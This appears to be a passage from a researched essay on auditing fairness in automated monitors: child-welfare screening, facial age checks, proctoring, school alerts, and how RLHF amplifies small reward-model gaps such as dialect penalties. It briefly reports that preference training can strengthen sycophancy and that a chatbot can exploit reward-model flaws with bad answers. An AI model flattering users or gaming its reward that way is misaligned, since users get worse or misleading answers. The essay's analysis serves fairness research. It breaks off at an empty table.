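Mistakes became rarer for both groups, which is the best evidence in the tool's favour. But the gap in investigations without a removal narrowed only from 5.8 to 5.6 points, and the gap in misses stayed at 1.5 points. These figures are shares of reports rather than false-flag rates or miss rates, so a group whose children are more often in danger can have more misses even if screeners treat everyone alike.

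Removal is also a decision by the child protection system and the courts. If they remove Black children too readily, the tool has the same problem as a moderator trained and tested on biased labels. The paper acknowledges that removal decisions may be biased, but argues that the tool is unlikely to have changed the bias. That is a reasonable defence of the before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't help in judging whether the remaining gap is fair.

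*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) describes the same problem in a national child-welfare model in Latin America. The model estimated how close a child was to a particular official intervention, but officials presented its scores as the child's risk of vulnerability. Indigenous children received higher predicted risk than others (1.0 against 0.78) even though the developers had deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, and the omission made the gap harder to monitor.

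### The critics' reanalysis and the county's answer

The tool's critics compared the screeners' decisions with those the county would have made by following the scores alone. In their original 2022 paper, the racial gap in investigation rates was 20% for the tool alone and 9% for the screeners using it. The county then sent them an updated dataset. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the full analysis on it in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* and found that the main result held. The tool alone would still have produced a wider gap than the screeners did using it.

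Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that this comparison is purely theoretical, because the county never meant the tool to decide alone. Both sides can be right, since screeners who use the tool may produce a smaller gap than either screeners without it or the tool alone. The before-and-after figures matter more if a county is deciding whether to go back to human judgement, while the critics' figures would be the better warning if it were thinking of extending the default to lower scores.

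Some of the tool's gap may arise because it scores every child in the home but shows the screener only the highest score, and reports involving Black children tend to involve more children. If each child had an independent 10% chance of scoring above 17, a two-child household would exceed that score 19% of the time and a four-child household 34%. Siblings' scores are correlated, so the real effect is smaller, but it still works against larger families. ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, an audit of the tool, examines how design choices like this can function as policy decisions.

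On its *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page, Allegheny County DHS disputes several points in an article about the tool and racial disparity. It responds more fully in a study it commissioned, *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023). The study reports that racial differences shrank with the tool "and surrounding policy and practice changes", so it is hard to credit the tool alone. The summary also cites agreement with "other independent studies", but one of those is an earlier version of the paper by Rittenhouse and the tool's two builders, so it is not fully independent.

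Evidence from elsewhere mostly points the same way. *Better Together* (2025), a field experiment in Colorado, randomly varied whether workers could see a similar tool's scores. Seeing the scores narrowed the racial gap in investigations of low-risk children, but the estimates are imprecise, and only about 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black. In *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, Eiermann studied more than a million investigations in 121 counties, where adopting such tools reduced confirmed findings of maltreatment among Black and Hispanic children and increased them among high-risk children.

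*Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being* (Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey, 2025) comes closest to settling whether an investigation helps a child. It compares children just above the score at which an investigation becomes the default with children just below it. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the default. In the following two months, children just above the score had fewer injuries and more preventive care, whatever their race. Their parents were also more likely to go to jail.

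Near the threshold, a flag both helps and harms children, and the help is considerable, so an auditor could reasonably treat a missed investigation as the worse outcome for them. But the study gives no reason to think that investigating a family with a score of 5 does any good.

### Age checks

Some online services estimate a user's age from a photograph. Under a policy called Challenge-25, anyone who looks 25 or older gets in, and everyone else has to prove their age another way. A miss is a minor who gets in without further proof, and a false flag is an adult who has to provide it.

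The US standards agency NIST tests the software on photographs from government files. Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, which they updated in August 2025, report results for 33 submissions from developers. On photographs from immigration offices, 30 of the 33 let through a larger share of girls aged 14 to 17 than of boys. Yoti's newest entry let through 5.6% of the girls and 0.8% of the boys. The gaps widen when NIST also divides people by region of birth, as in these results for 17-year-olds who passed as 25 or older:

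| Algorithm | Girls, East Africa | Girls, East Asia | Girls, East Europe | Boys, East Africa | Boys, East Asia | Boys, East Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia 001 | 4% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Regula 000 | 7% | 1.3% | 2% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Innovatrics 001 | 17% | 1.4% | 2% | 2% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Yoti 003 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| Neurotechnology 000 | 39% | 24% | 12% | 76% | 36% | 6% |

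Innovatrics' algorithm missed 17-year-old girls born in East Africa about 40 times as often as boys born in East Asia. It would still pass the four-fifths rule if an auditor compared the shares of minors it correctly stopped, because 83% for the girls divided by 99.6% for the boys is 0.83. Boys are sometimes the least protected, as with Neurotechnology's older algorithm, which let through three-quarters of the boys born in East Africa.

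Region of birth is a proxy for ethnicity. NIST doesn't infer skin tone from the photographs, partly for technical reasons and partly because it expects the software to react to many other features of a face. Its tables therefore can't show how much of a gap comes from skin tone. *Dorsal Hand Images for Immersive (XR) and Privacy-preserving Age Assurance* (2026) tested skin tone directly, using photographs of the back of the hand, and found no significant difference between light, medium and dark skin. At the recommended setting, though, the check passed only 48% of adults.

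The face-based systems inconvenience fewer adults. Under Challenge-25, the five algorithms in the table would ask 9% to 13% of adults aged 18 to 71 for proof of age. With these systems, either sex can be at a disadvantage. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*, on NIST's May 2026 results, reports that demographic gaps are shrinking among the newest algorithms. But one of them, from Entrust, wrongly judged 12.8% of men to be under the required age, compared with 6.0% of women. Software that tends to overestimate women's ages will challenge fewer women but let through more girls. An auditor who tested only adults would conclude that it favoured women and would miss the girls it wrongly let through.

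A website that mistakes a 16-year-old for an adult lets him in, perhaps to material that the law was meant to keep from him. If the same mistake is made when he seeks asylum at the UK border, he could lose the protection owed to a child. The Home Office plans to use facial age estimation there from 2027 to support officers' first decisions about people who say they are children (Jha, 2026, *Classified Before Heard*). People whom officers class as adults go into adult accommodation and may be detained. The journalism organisation Lighthouse Reports analysed a leaked internal test, in which the system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults on the poor-quality images typical of a border.

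Officers also mistake children for adults without software. An official inspection of a sample of cases from 2023–24 included 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose ages local authorities later decided. The local authorities found that 22 of them were children. These were probably the more doubtful cases, so the figure isn't an error rate. A fair test of the software would compare its results with officers' decisions on the same people.

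### Exam proctoring and school alerts

Disparities in exam proctoring are easy to judge, because a flag for suspected cheating brings the student no help. In *Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software*, Yoder-Himes and colleagues (2022) found that the software they studied flagged Black students and students with darker skin for review more often than other students. Men and women had similar flag rates overall, but women with the darkest skin had by far the highest rate. Face software has changed a good deal since then, so the result is a reason to test current products, but it doesn't show how large their gaps are.

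That study didn't compare disabled students with others. A program that treats movement or a glance away from the screen as suspicious is likely to flag a student who has a tic or needs to stand up during a long exam. Universities already record which students have approved adjustments for a disability, so an auditor could compare flag rates without a proxy. However, disabled students who never applied for an adjustment would be counted as non-disabled.

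A school safety alert can help or harm the student it flags. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the monitoring company Gaggle had alerted schools in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months, and officials considered almost two-thirds of them non-issues. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. Some of those may have saved a life, and some may have traumatised a child who was in no danger. The totals don't show which hospitalisations had which effect, or how either outcome was distributed between groups.

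The main evidence on LGBTQ students is a survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, which found in 2022 that 29% of them said monitoring software had outed them or someone they knew. Several students may have had the same case in mind, so the figure doesn't measure what share were outed, and it doesn't measure how often monitors flag LGBTQ students. Even an accurate monitor would probably flag a larger share of LGBTQ teenagers than of their classmates, because they report suicidal thoughts more often. Outing a student to their parents is a harm even when the alert is correct, and schools could avoid much of it by not telling parents what the message was about.

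An auditor would struggle to measure any of this by group. Schools record race and disability but rarely sexual orientation, and recording it would create another record that could out a pupil. An anonymous survey run by someone outside the school would be safer, but nobody could match the answers to individual alerts.

### Choosing the adverse outcome before testing

A sensible auditor would write down which outcomes count as harm before looking at any group's figures. For these monitors, the list might be:

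| Monitor | What a flag leads to | Outcomes to count as adverse |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect screening | An investigation | A child left in danger; an investigation that finds nothing |
| Age check on a website | A request for proof of age | A minor who gets in; an adult who can't |
| Age check at a border | Treatment as a child | A child treated as an adult; an adult housed with children |
| Exam proctoring | A review for cheating | A flag on an honest student |
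| School alert | A call to a counsellor, a parent or the police | A pupil in danger whom nobody reaches; police contact or outing |

As with COMPAS, a single dataset can support opposite conclusions. In Allegheny County, an auditor who favored the tool could report that the racial gap in investigations fell by almost a third, while one who opposed it could use the ratio of the two groups' misses to report that Black children's disadvantage grew from 2.0 to 2.3 times the white figure. Both calculations are correct and use Rittenhouse and colleagues' numbers.

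## How a small gap in a reward model's scores becomes a large gap in behaviour

A reward model affects people only through the chatbot trained on its scores, so before listing outcomes for people, an auditor has to work out what a gap in scores means and how training will change it.

### What a gap of half a point means

Developers usually fit reward models to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the logistic formula given earlier, which comes from a 1952 model by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The formula converts the first answer's score minus the second's into the probability that a person picks the first. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73% and 3 gives 95%.

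Suppose a tenant asks how to get the heating repaired, and the reward model scores two answers that contain the same advice. It gives 2.0 to the one in standard English and 1.5 to the one in a dialect. The predicted chance that a person would pick the standard English answer is

1 / (1 + e^−0.5) = 62%

which leaves 38% for the dialect answer. The impact ratio is 0.61, so the dialect answer fails the four-fifths rule. With two answers, the ratio is always e^−gap, and any gap above about 0.22 fails.

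The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so adding 10 points to the score of every answer to the tenant's question wouldn't change them. Fitting a model to pairs of answers to the same prompt therefore doesn't give the scores a common baseline across prompts, and an answer that scores 2.0 on one question isn't necessarily better than one that scores 1.5 on another.

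### What training does to the gap

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) sets out the standard objective, under which developers train the chatbot to maximise its average score minus a penalty for drifting from the model they started with. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, multiplied by a number called beta. The penalty keeps answers varied and makes it harder for the chatbot to get high scores with bad answers that exploit flaws in the reward model.

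The best possible solution has an exact form, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

trained probability ∝ starting probability × e^(score / beta)

Suppose the chatbot initially gives the tenant the standard English answer half the time and the dialect answer the other half. With beta at 0.1, dividing the gap of 0.5 by beta gives 5, and e^5 is about 148. After training, the chatbot gives the standard English answer about 148 times for every dialect answer, so the dialect answer's share falls from 50% to about 0.7%.

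| Beta | Dialect answers after training | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 26.9% | 0.37 |
| 0.25 | 11.9% | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.007 |

At a beta of 1, the chatbot gives each answer as often as people would pick it. A smaller beta exaggerates their preference because training raises the odds to the power of 1/beta, or the tenth power when beta is 0.1. *RLVF* (2024) shows the same pattern for a related training method.

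A gap that looks negligible in the scores can therefore matter after training. If the dialect answer scored only 0.023 lower, the reward model would predict that people pick it 49.4% of the time, an impact ratio of 0.98. With beta at 0.1, the ratio after training would be 0.79, just under the four-fifths threshold.

This can happen even when the reward model is accurate. If people really would pick the standard English answer 62 times in 100, training would still turn that mild preference into a model that gives the standard English answer almost every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse".

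The calculation assumes that there are only two kinds of answer, that every dialect answer receives the same penalty and that the chatbot starts from an even split. A chatbot that began with 5% dialect answers would end with about 0.04%. The effect of beta also depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving beta. A penalty of 0.5 may therefore be trivial in one reward model and severe in another.

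The largest assumption is that training reaches the best possible solution, which it doesn't in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO, a widely used training algorithm, as an approximate optimiser, and developers usually limit the size of each update. In one recent experiment at Meta, researchers set beta to 0.001 and rescaled the scores for each prompt to a common spread. With those settings, the formula would turn a gap of one hundredth of a standard deviation into odds of 22,000 to 1. The run lasted 1,000 updates and almost certainly produced far smaller odds. The table therefore shows which way training pushes a chatbot and how far it could go, but doesn't predict how far it will go.

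### Gaps that training cancels

The formula uses scores only to compare answers to the same prompt. If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, the bonus multiplies all the answers' weights by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled into probabilities that add up to 1. An auditor can therefore find a large, statistically solid gap in scores between prompts that has no effect on the finished chatbot.

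In the Meta experiment, Demir, Shen and colleagues (*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, 2026) wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in a stated race or sex, such as a white person and a Black person each asking how to reach a savings goal. They kept the pairs in which the difference shouldn't change the answer, then had a reward model called Skywork score identical answers under both prompts. On average, an answer scored 0.24 higher when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.24 higher when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

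The 0.24 is a bonus that all answers to the prompt share, so it cancels out. Demir and colleagues also found a smaller effect that doesn't cancel. Answers scored better under the prompt that had produced them, by about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for sex. The reward model therefore rewarded tailoring an answer to the person's race or sex, even though the researchers had chosen questions where neither should matter. If a model started out using two otherwise equally good styles equally often, training with a beta of 0.1 would lead it to give men one style about 82% of the time and women the other just as often.

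*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used eight reward models to score 2,000 abstracts of scientific papers from each of eight fields, and treated the fields as occupational groups. All eight models had statistically significant gaps in average score between fields, and in each model at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields differed. But these results are hard to interpret because each abstract answered a different prompt, so a physicist's score and an economist's may not be on the same scale.

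Song and colleagues' measure of the size of the gap has a similar fault, because it divides the widest gap by the average score, which depends on an arbitrary zero point when a model is fitted only to pairs. The results ranged from about 10% to 263%. The top-ranked model had one of the smallest gaps on this measure but the second-strongest differences between fields on their significance test. The second result counts against their conclusion that the best reward models are also the fairest.

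Using different prompts for different groups makes sense, because people in different groups ask different questions and rarely say who they are. An auditor can allow for this by comparing the reward model's accuracy across groups instead of its average scores. Accuracy is how often the better of two answers to the same prompt scores higher, and it doesn't depend on how high the scores are overall.

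### Dialect

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how often 17 reward models preferred the better of two answers to a prompt. They used 1,843 prompts from a standard test, and compared the original text with a version translated by published rules into African American English, which they call African American Language. Every model was less accurate on the translated version, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most. Twelve of the 17 drops were statistically significant.

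One of these errors concerned a request for a partner's iPhone PIN. When the request was in mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal above an answer that gave the number. When the prompt was changed to "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the number higher. Training on these scores would push a chatbot towards helping one user break into a phone and refusing another who asked for the same thing.

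Mire and colleagues also found that when the prompt was in African American Language, all 17 models scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in African American Language, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. When the prompt was in mainstream English, the gap was slightly larger in most cases. Because each comparison holds the prompt fixed, training can amplify the gap.

The study's weak point is its translation. Speakers had checked that the rules preserved meaning, but they rated texts produced with the respelling rules only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. Some of the penalty may therefore be for odd spelling, which the study didn't test with a typo control like the one Kim and colleagues used on image filters. *One Bias After Another* (2026) suggests a related explanation, that reward models can score familiar phrasing above better answers.

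On 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written or translated, mostly tweets, nine models scored the African American Language version higher, six scored the mainstream version higher, and two showed no clear difference. These texts had no prompts and didn't resemble chatbot answers, so they are also a poor test of a reward model. Together, the results make a drop in accuracy likely, but its size in real use is uncertain.

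*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) looked for dialect gaps at every stage of building a language model, including the reward model. Ten reward models scored the same correct answer to each reasoning problem twice, once with the problem written in standard English and once in African American Vernacular English. Averaged over the models, scores for algorithm problems were 0.43 higher in standard English, but scores in the dialect were 0.08 higher for logic problems and 0.14 higher for planning problems. Maths problems showed no significant difference.

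Yang also had the models score single words or fragments as replies to a question about the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than fragments found only in standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". Yang concludes in the introduction that reward models favour dialect words in isolation "yet penalize them in context". The results by task don't support such a general penalty, because whether dialect scores lower or higher than standard English depends on the subject.

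Neither result shows what training would do to a chatbot. A problem written in two dialects is two different prompts, so some or all of those gaps may cancel out in training. The fragments answer the same prompt, but "lil" and "Calculate" differ in meaning as well as dialect, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question. Yang ran no training and says the study can't identify when the disparities enter a model.

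### Whom a reward model serves

Even if an auditor can group a reward model's results by rater, by user or by the people described, they still have to decide whose disadvantage matters most.

*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often nine reward models ranked pairs of chatbot answers the same way as human raters did, using an existing dataset of ratings from over 1,500 people around the world. The gap in agreement between the best- and worst-matched groups of raters was 3.5 to 8.4 percentage points by ethnicity, 7.8 to 16.1 by religion and 0.8 to 5.6 by gender.

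As with moderators, a best-to-worst gap is partly noise when there are many groups. One model's 10.1-point gap by religion was not statistically significant. Li and colleagues also treat every pair as independent, although many come from the same rater, so the significant gaps are less certain than they look. Most of the gaps by ethnicity and location are probably real, since they are significant by a wide margin for most of the models.

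A low match rate doesn't by itself show that the reward model is biased against a group, because no single set of scores can match everyone in a group whose members disagree with one another. But using one set of scores for everyone puts any minority at a disadvantage. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz warn that a single reward model trained on everybody's preferences favours dominant groups.

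Suppose that 80% of raters prefer a blunt answer to a medical question, and 20%, most of them from one religious community, prefer a gentler one. A reward model that predicts these choices perfectly scores the blunt answer 1.39 higher. If the chatbot gave both answers equally often before training, and beta is 0.1, the formula implies that the trained chatbot would give the gentler answer less than once in a million times.

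In another experiment, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group might, then compared the reward model's scores. Answers written as a non-religious person averaged −6.3, and those written as a Buddhist −7.2. Answers written as a white person averaged −5.5, and those written as an Indigenous person −6.3. Because language models wrote them, the answers may be caricatures of these groups, and a low score for a caricature could even be desirable.

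Users have the best claim to be the protected group, because the chatbot's mistakes affect them. Raters matter mainly because they represent users. A developer whose raters all came from one country could treat every rater fairly and still build a chatbot that serves the rest of the world badly. Mire and colleagues' accuracy test comes closest to measuring harm to users, since it shows whether someone who writes in a dialect would get the worse answer more often.

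Their finding about steering towards mainstream English is harder to classify as harm. They cite a study in which speakers of African American Language rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. They also cite research finding that some speakers resent having to switch to mainstream English to get good results. Many users might want a chatbot that understands their dialect and replies in standard English. For them, the fall from 50% to 0.7% in the tenant example would be an improvement. An auditor should ask speakers before counting this steering as an adverse outcome.

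An answer can harm the people it describes even if they never use the chatbot. If a manager asks what a female executive does and the answer relies on a stereotype, the manager and the raters may both be satisfied. Measuring a reward model's agreement with raters can't reveal this kind of harm. High agreement could even hide it, because a reward model that matched one religious group's choices more closely might also give higher scores to answers that disparage another group.

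### From scores to a trained chatbot

Demir and colleagues first trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to answer 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, so that it would start with as little bias as possible. They then trained it on Skywork's scores for 1,000 updates. Its answers became more helpful, but the gap between groups grew on a test of yes-or-no decisions such as loan approvals.

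Three language models then judged the trained model's written answers. They assessed whether the advice, the tone and the ability assumed of the person would stay the same for someone of another race or sex, and whether the answer added uninvited remarks about race or sex. The scores fell on all four criteria during training. Agreement between the judges was weak, at 0.26 where chance would give 0, partly because most answers scored near the top. The average scores are more reliable than any single judgement, but they come from one small model and one reward model.

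The researchers give an example from a version they trained with an extra step meant to reduce the differences. Asked about the role of a male change management executive, it listed planning, training and managing risk. For a female executive, it added "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" to the duties. A reader who saw only one of the answers would not know that the duties differed by gender.

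Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, found much less change. They gave Meta's Llama 3 8B sentences such as "A person who says [a tweet] is", with the tweet in either African American English or standard English, and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. Before preference training, it linked very flattering and very unflattering words with African American English and neutral ones with standard English. The pattern was much the same after training by any of three methods, and it persisted even when they trained the model on preference data translated into African American English.

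Ordinary fine-tuning before preference training made the associations harder to shift. Preference training moved the relative probability of a personality trait towards African American English by about 19% on average without that earlier step, compared with about 5% with it.

One of the three training methods used a reward model called OffsetBias, which Mire and colleagues also tested. In their tests, its accuracy dropped by 5 points on African American Language, and it scored mainstream English higher in both the translated and the human-written texts. Training on its scores still left the pattern of associations largely intact, so a reward model with a measurable dialect gap doesn't necessarily change everything a chatbot associates with that dialect.

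The two training studies are compatible because they measured different things. Preference training acts on differences between the answers that a model gives in training. Demir and colleagues tested answers to the same kinds of prompts they trained on, while Barnhart and colleagues tested what the model associated with speakers, which their training data barely covered. Barnhart and colleagues also updated only a small set of added weights, mostly in a single pass through the data, and acknowledge that their settings may not have been the best. Training for longer or updating more of the weights might have had a larger effect. Preference training can also strengthen sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, according to work that *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reviews.

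### What an audit of the reward model can establish

An auditor with access only to the reward model can find out which of two answers training would favour for a given prompt. The auditor can also check whether the reward model picks the better answer less often when prompts are in a dialect. Both findings are useful before training starts, when it is still easy to replace the preference data.

An auditor can't tell from the reward model alone how large the gap will be in the finished chatbot. That depends on beta, the scale of the scores, the length of training and the starting model's answers. Penalizing an answer that the starting model never produces has no effect, because the formula multiplies by the answer's starting probability, which is zero. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees about how fairness carries over from a reward model to the model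 trained on it, but they apply to reward models built under its own fairness constraints.

A chatbot can still be biased even if an audit finds no gap in its reward model's scores. If two answers score the same, training leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, including any bias from earlier stages. Yang found that, before any preference training, nine models were worse at predicting text in African American Vernacular English than the same text in standard English, and a perfectly even-handed reward model would not correct that.

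Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on pairs of answers. An auditor can still recover a score by comparing how likely the chatbot is to give an answer before and after training, as Mire and colleagues did for some of their 17 models. The auditor needs access to both versions of the chatbot.

An auditor who has both versions can also test the behaviour directly by giving them the same matched prompts and comparing their answers. Demir and colleagues did this by changing the gendered words in the answers written for women and scoring them under the men's prompt, alongside the answers written for men. The two sets scored almost the same before training, but their scores diverged after ordinary training, which showed that the model had learned to answer men and women differently.

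Using the reward model as the judge will miss any stereotype that it scores highly. An outside test can also miss bias. On BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotyping, the model that Demir and colleagues trained in the ordinary way looked less biased than before training, even though its written answers had become worse on all four counts. An auditor would do better to have people from the affected groups read the written answers in pairs, without telling them which version of the chatbot produced each pair.

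## Whether a gap can be narrowed without losing protection

An employer who has proved business necessity still loses a disparate impact case if another practice would serve the business as well with a smaller gap between groups. For an AI moderator, the equivalent question is whether engineers could make it remove fewer of group B's harmless posts without letting more abuse through. Supporters of the doctrine think engineers nearly always could. Sceptics doubt the gains are large, and worry that a company could never prove it had searched enough for alternatives.

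### Different models with the same accuracy

The supporters rely on model multiplicity, the idea behind Bains's call for companies to look for fairer models of equal accuracy. Such models exist because changing a random choice in training, such as the order of the training examples, or a design choice, such as which inputs to include, changes which people the model gets wrong.

In the original moderation log, the moderator wrongly removed 60 of group A's 9,740 harmless posts and 30 of group B's 960. Suppose engineers retrain it from a different random start, and the new version wrongly removes 80 of A's and 10 of B's while missing the same 30 rule-breaking posts. Both versions make 120 mistakes in 11,000 posts, but the false-flag rate rises from 0.6% to 0.8% for group A and falls from 3.1% to 1.0% for group B.

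Black, Koepke and colleagues argue in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that when a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less disparate impact almost always exists. They concede that the improvement may be small, especially if the first model makes few errors, which leaves few to redistribute.

If an alternative model makes the same total number of mistakes, it can make fewer about group B only by making more about somebody else. In the example, the alternative removes 20 more harmless posts by group A. The law allows this because it requires only that the alternative serve the company's purpose. A stricter test, under which no group's error rate may rise, would rule out this alternative and favour models that make fewer mistakes overall.

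### How close counts as equally effective

Black and colleagues report that some courts have required an "equally effective" or "equally valid" alternative, while the EEOC has suggested "comparably effective". Lenders have searched for alternatives longer than most. According to *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), they may accept a model within one or two percentage points of the current one's performance, one within its margin of error, or one that at least beats an earlier version. In interviews for *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), a few participants described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest within 1–2% of the best performance. Other companies searched much less, and participants said regulators had given no clear guidance on how to test.

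A two-point tolerance in accuracy would be far too loose for a moderator. The moderator in the log judges 98.9% of posts correctly. Only 300 of the 11,000 posts break the rules, so a moderator that removed nothing would still judge about 97.3% correctly. It would be within the tolerance and have no gap between groups, but it would leave up every threat. An auditor therefore has to hold the miss rate and the false-flag rate steady separately.

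### Alternatives that look better only on paper

An alternative may also do well only on the data used to find it. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove an extreme version of this in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* If no two cases are identical, someone can always construct a rule with perfect accuracy on one dataset and no gap on another. For a moderator, such a rule could store the right answers to the company's test posts and remove a random 3% of each group's posts from the live log. It would score better than any real moderator on both measures but would be useless for moderating new posts.

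Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on data they set aside. Laufer and colleagues point out that a court has no such data, because both sides have already seen all of it. They propose that an alternative should count only if one can reasonably expect it to be at least as accurate in future and to have a significantly smaller gap. They would judge whether a company was at fault using only the data it had before launch, but would use all the available data to decide what it should do next.

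The problem is easier to solve for moderation than for lending, because a platform receives new posts every day. An auditor can run both moderators on next week's posts and have reviewers label a sample. A lender may wait years to learn who repays, and never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Laufer and colleagues also tested how much simple retraining achieves. They trained thousands of models on the public Adult dataset to predict who earns over $50,000. They repeatedly drew 100 of these models, picked the one with the smallest gap between groups on one set of people, and measured it on another set. The table compares the chosen model with the average of the 100. Usefulness here is the share of high earners the model identifies, minus a weighted penalty for false positives.

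| Type of model | Change in the gap | Change in usefulness | How often the choice really had the smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | −4.5 points | −0.011 (not significant) | 73% |
| Logistic regression | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, resampled data | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |
| Random forest, new random seed | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |

The gap narrowed in every case, and usefulness also rose for the random forests. On a second, much smaller dataset about German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, retraining produced no significant change. The gains are modest, and only the random forests clearly meet the strict standard.

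The last column shows a legal problem, because a company that searches honestly will often reject the model that later turns out to have the smallest gap. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model could be evidence against a company, while Laufer and colleagues warn against punishing companies for rejecting models that look better in hindsight. A dated record of each candidate model's test results would let a court distinguish an honest mistake from a refusal to use a model the company knew had a smaller gap.

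Finding the best alternative is also computationally hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly. They consider this a weak excuse, since a company that knew its population's statistics could quickly get as close to the best answer as it liked. Getting close is enough if an alternative has to be noticeably better to count.

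### Searching with both error rates held down

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, built software that finds the model with the smallest gap among those whose overall false negative and false positive rates are no higher than the current model's. They allowed half a point of slack when the current model was of a more complex type. The software searches only linear models, which add up weighted inputs and compare the total with a threshold. For these it can sometimes prove that no better alternative exists, which would give a company a real defence.

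They ran 18 searches on three datasets, each limited to an hour. In 14, the software proved that it had found the best linear model. In one of the others, the lender's model refused good borrowers with thin credit files 13.9 percentage points more often than other good borrowers. The alternative model cut that gap to 3.3 points. It also had slightly lower overall rates of wrongful refusals (50.9%, compared with 52.3%) and bad loans (8.6%, compared with 9.6%).

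The reductions held up on new data in 15 of the 18 searches, but some of the reported improvements look implausibly large. For the German dataset, the search used only about 200 people, and one alternative model wrongly refused none of the good borrowers among them, compared with 36% for the original model. This is probably the overfitting that Laufer and colleagues warn about.

Moderation needs a stricter condition on errors. Gillis and colleagues cap only the totals across groups, so a search could lower group B's miss rate by raising group A's. To protect everyone, an auditor would cap both error rates for each group. The method is also limited to linear models, so it can't search over a whole guard model, but engineers could apply it to the final step, where a system combines its scores for threats, insults and so on into one decision.

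### Why a new threshold is not enough

Raising a moderator's threshold is easy and reduces the number of harmless posts it flags, but it also makes the moderator miss more harmful ones. It may also fail to close the gap if the same threshold applies to everyone. *How AI Fails* (2025) plots a toxicity model's false-flag rate at every threshold. The rate is higher for African American English than for standard English except at the extremes, where the model flags almost everything or almost nothing.

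Engineers could set a separate threshold for each dialect, if the law allowed it. How much protection that would cost depends on how well the model separates harmful text from harmless text in the dialect. A standard measure of separation is

*d′* = *z*(share of harmful cases flagged) − *z*(share of harmless cases flagged)

where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. If the scores for harmful and harmless text form bell curves of equal width, *d′* is the distance between their centres, and moving the threshold doesn't change it. The table applies the formula to the error rates that Kim and colleagues measured for NSFW-T, the image-prompt filter with the widest dialect gaps. The last column estimates the miss rate if engineers gave each variety its own threshold to bring its false-flag rate to 15.6%, the rate for standard English.

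| Variety of English | *d′* | Miss rate now | Miss rate with its own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 1.58 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| African American | 1.64 | 11.9% | about 27% |
| Chicano | 0.87 | 23.9% | about 56% |

The filter's *d′* is about the same in African American English as in standard English, so a separate threshold would make both error rates nearly equal across the two varieties. But the filter would then miss more than twice as many harmful prompts in African American English as it does now. In Chicano English, the same change would let through over half of the harmful prompts. Lowering the false-flag rate in Chicano English to 15.6% without missing more harmful prompts than now would require increasing *d′* from 0.87 to about 1.7, which changing the threshold cannot do.

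### Retraining a filter on dialect

Kim and colleagues tried to improve the separation itself by retraining DistilBERT, the small language model underlying NSFW-T, on their own prompts. They kept a tenth of the original prompts and all their dialect versions for testing, so the model never trained on a paraphrase of a test prompt. Every training set was the same size, about 4,150 prompts, and they averaged the results of ten runs.

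Ordinary training minimises the average error on the data developers supply. In balanced data, each of the six varieties of English makes up a sixth of the prompts. Balanced sampling keeps an unbalanced dataset but draws harmful and harmless prompts in each variety equally often, so the model sees the rare dialect prompts repeatedly. The worst-group method, GroupDRO, samples the same way but also concentrates on whichever group the model currently handles worst.

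| Share of standard English | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst group's accuracy | Average gap in false flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
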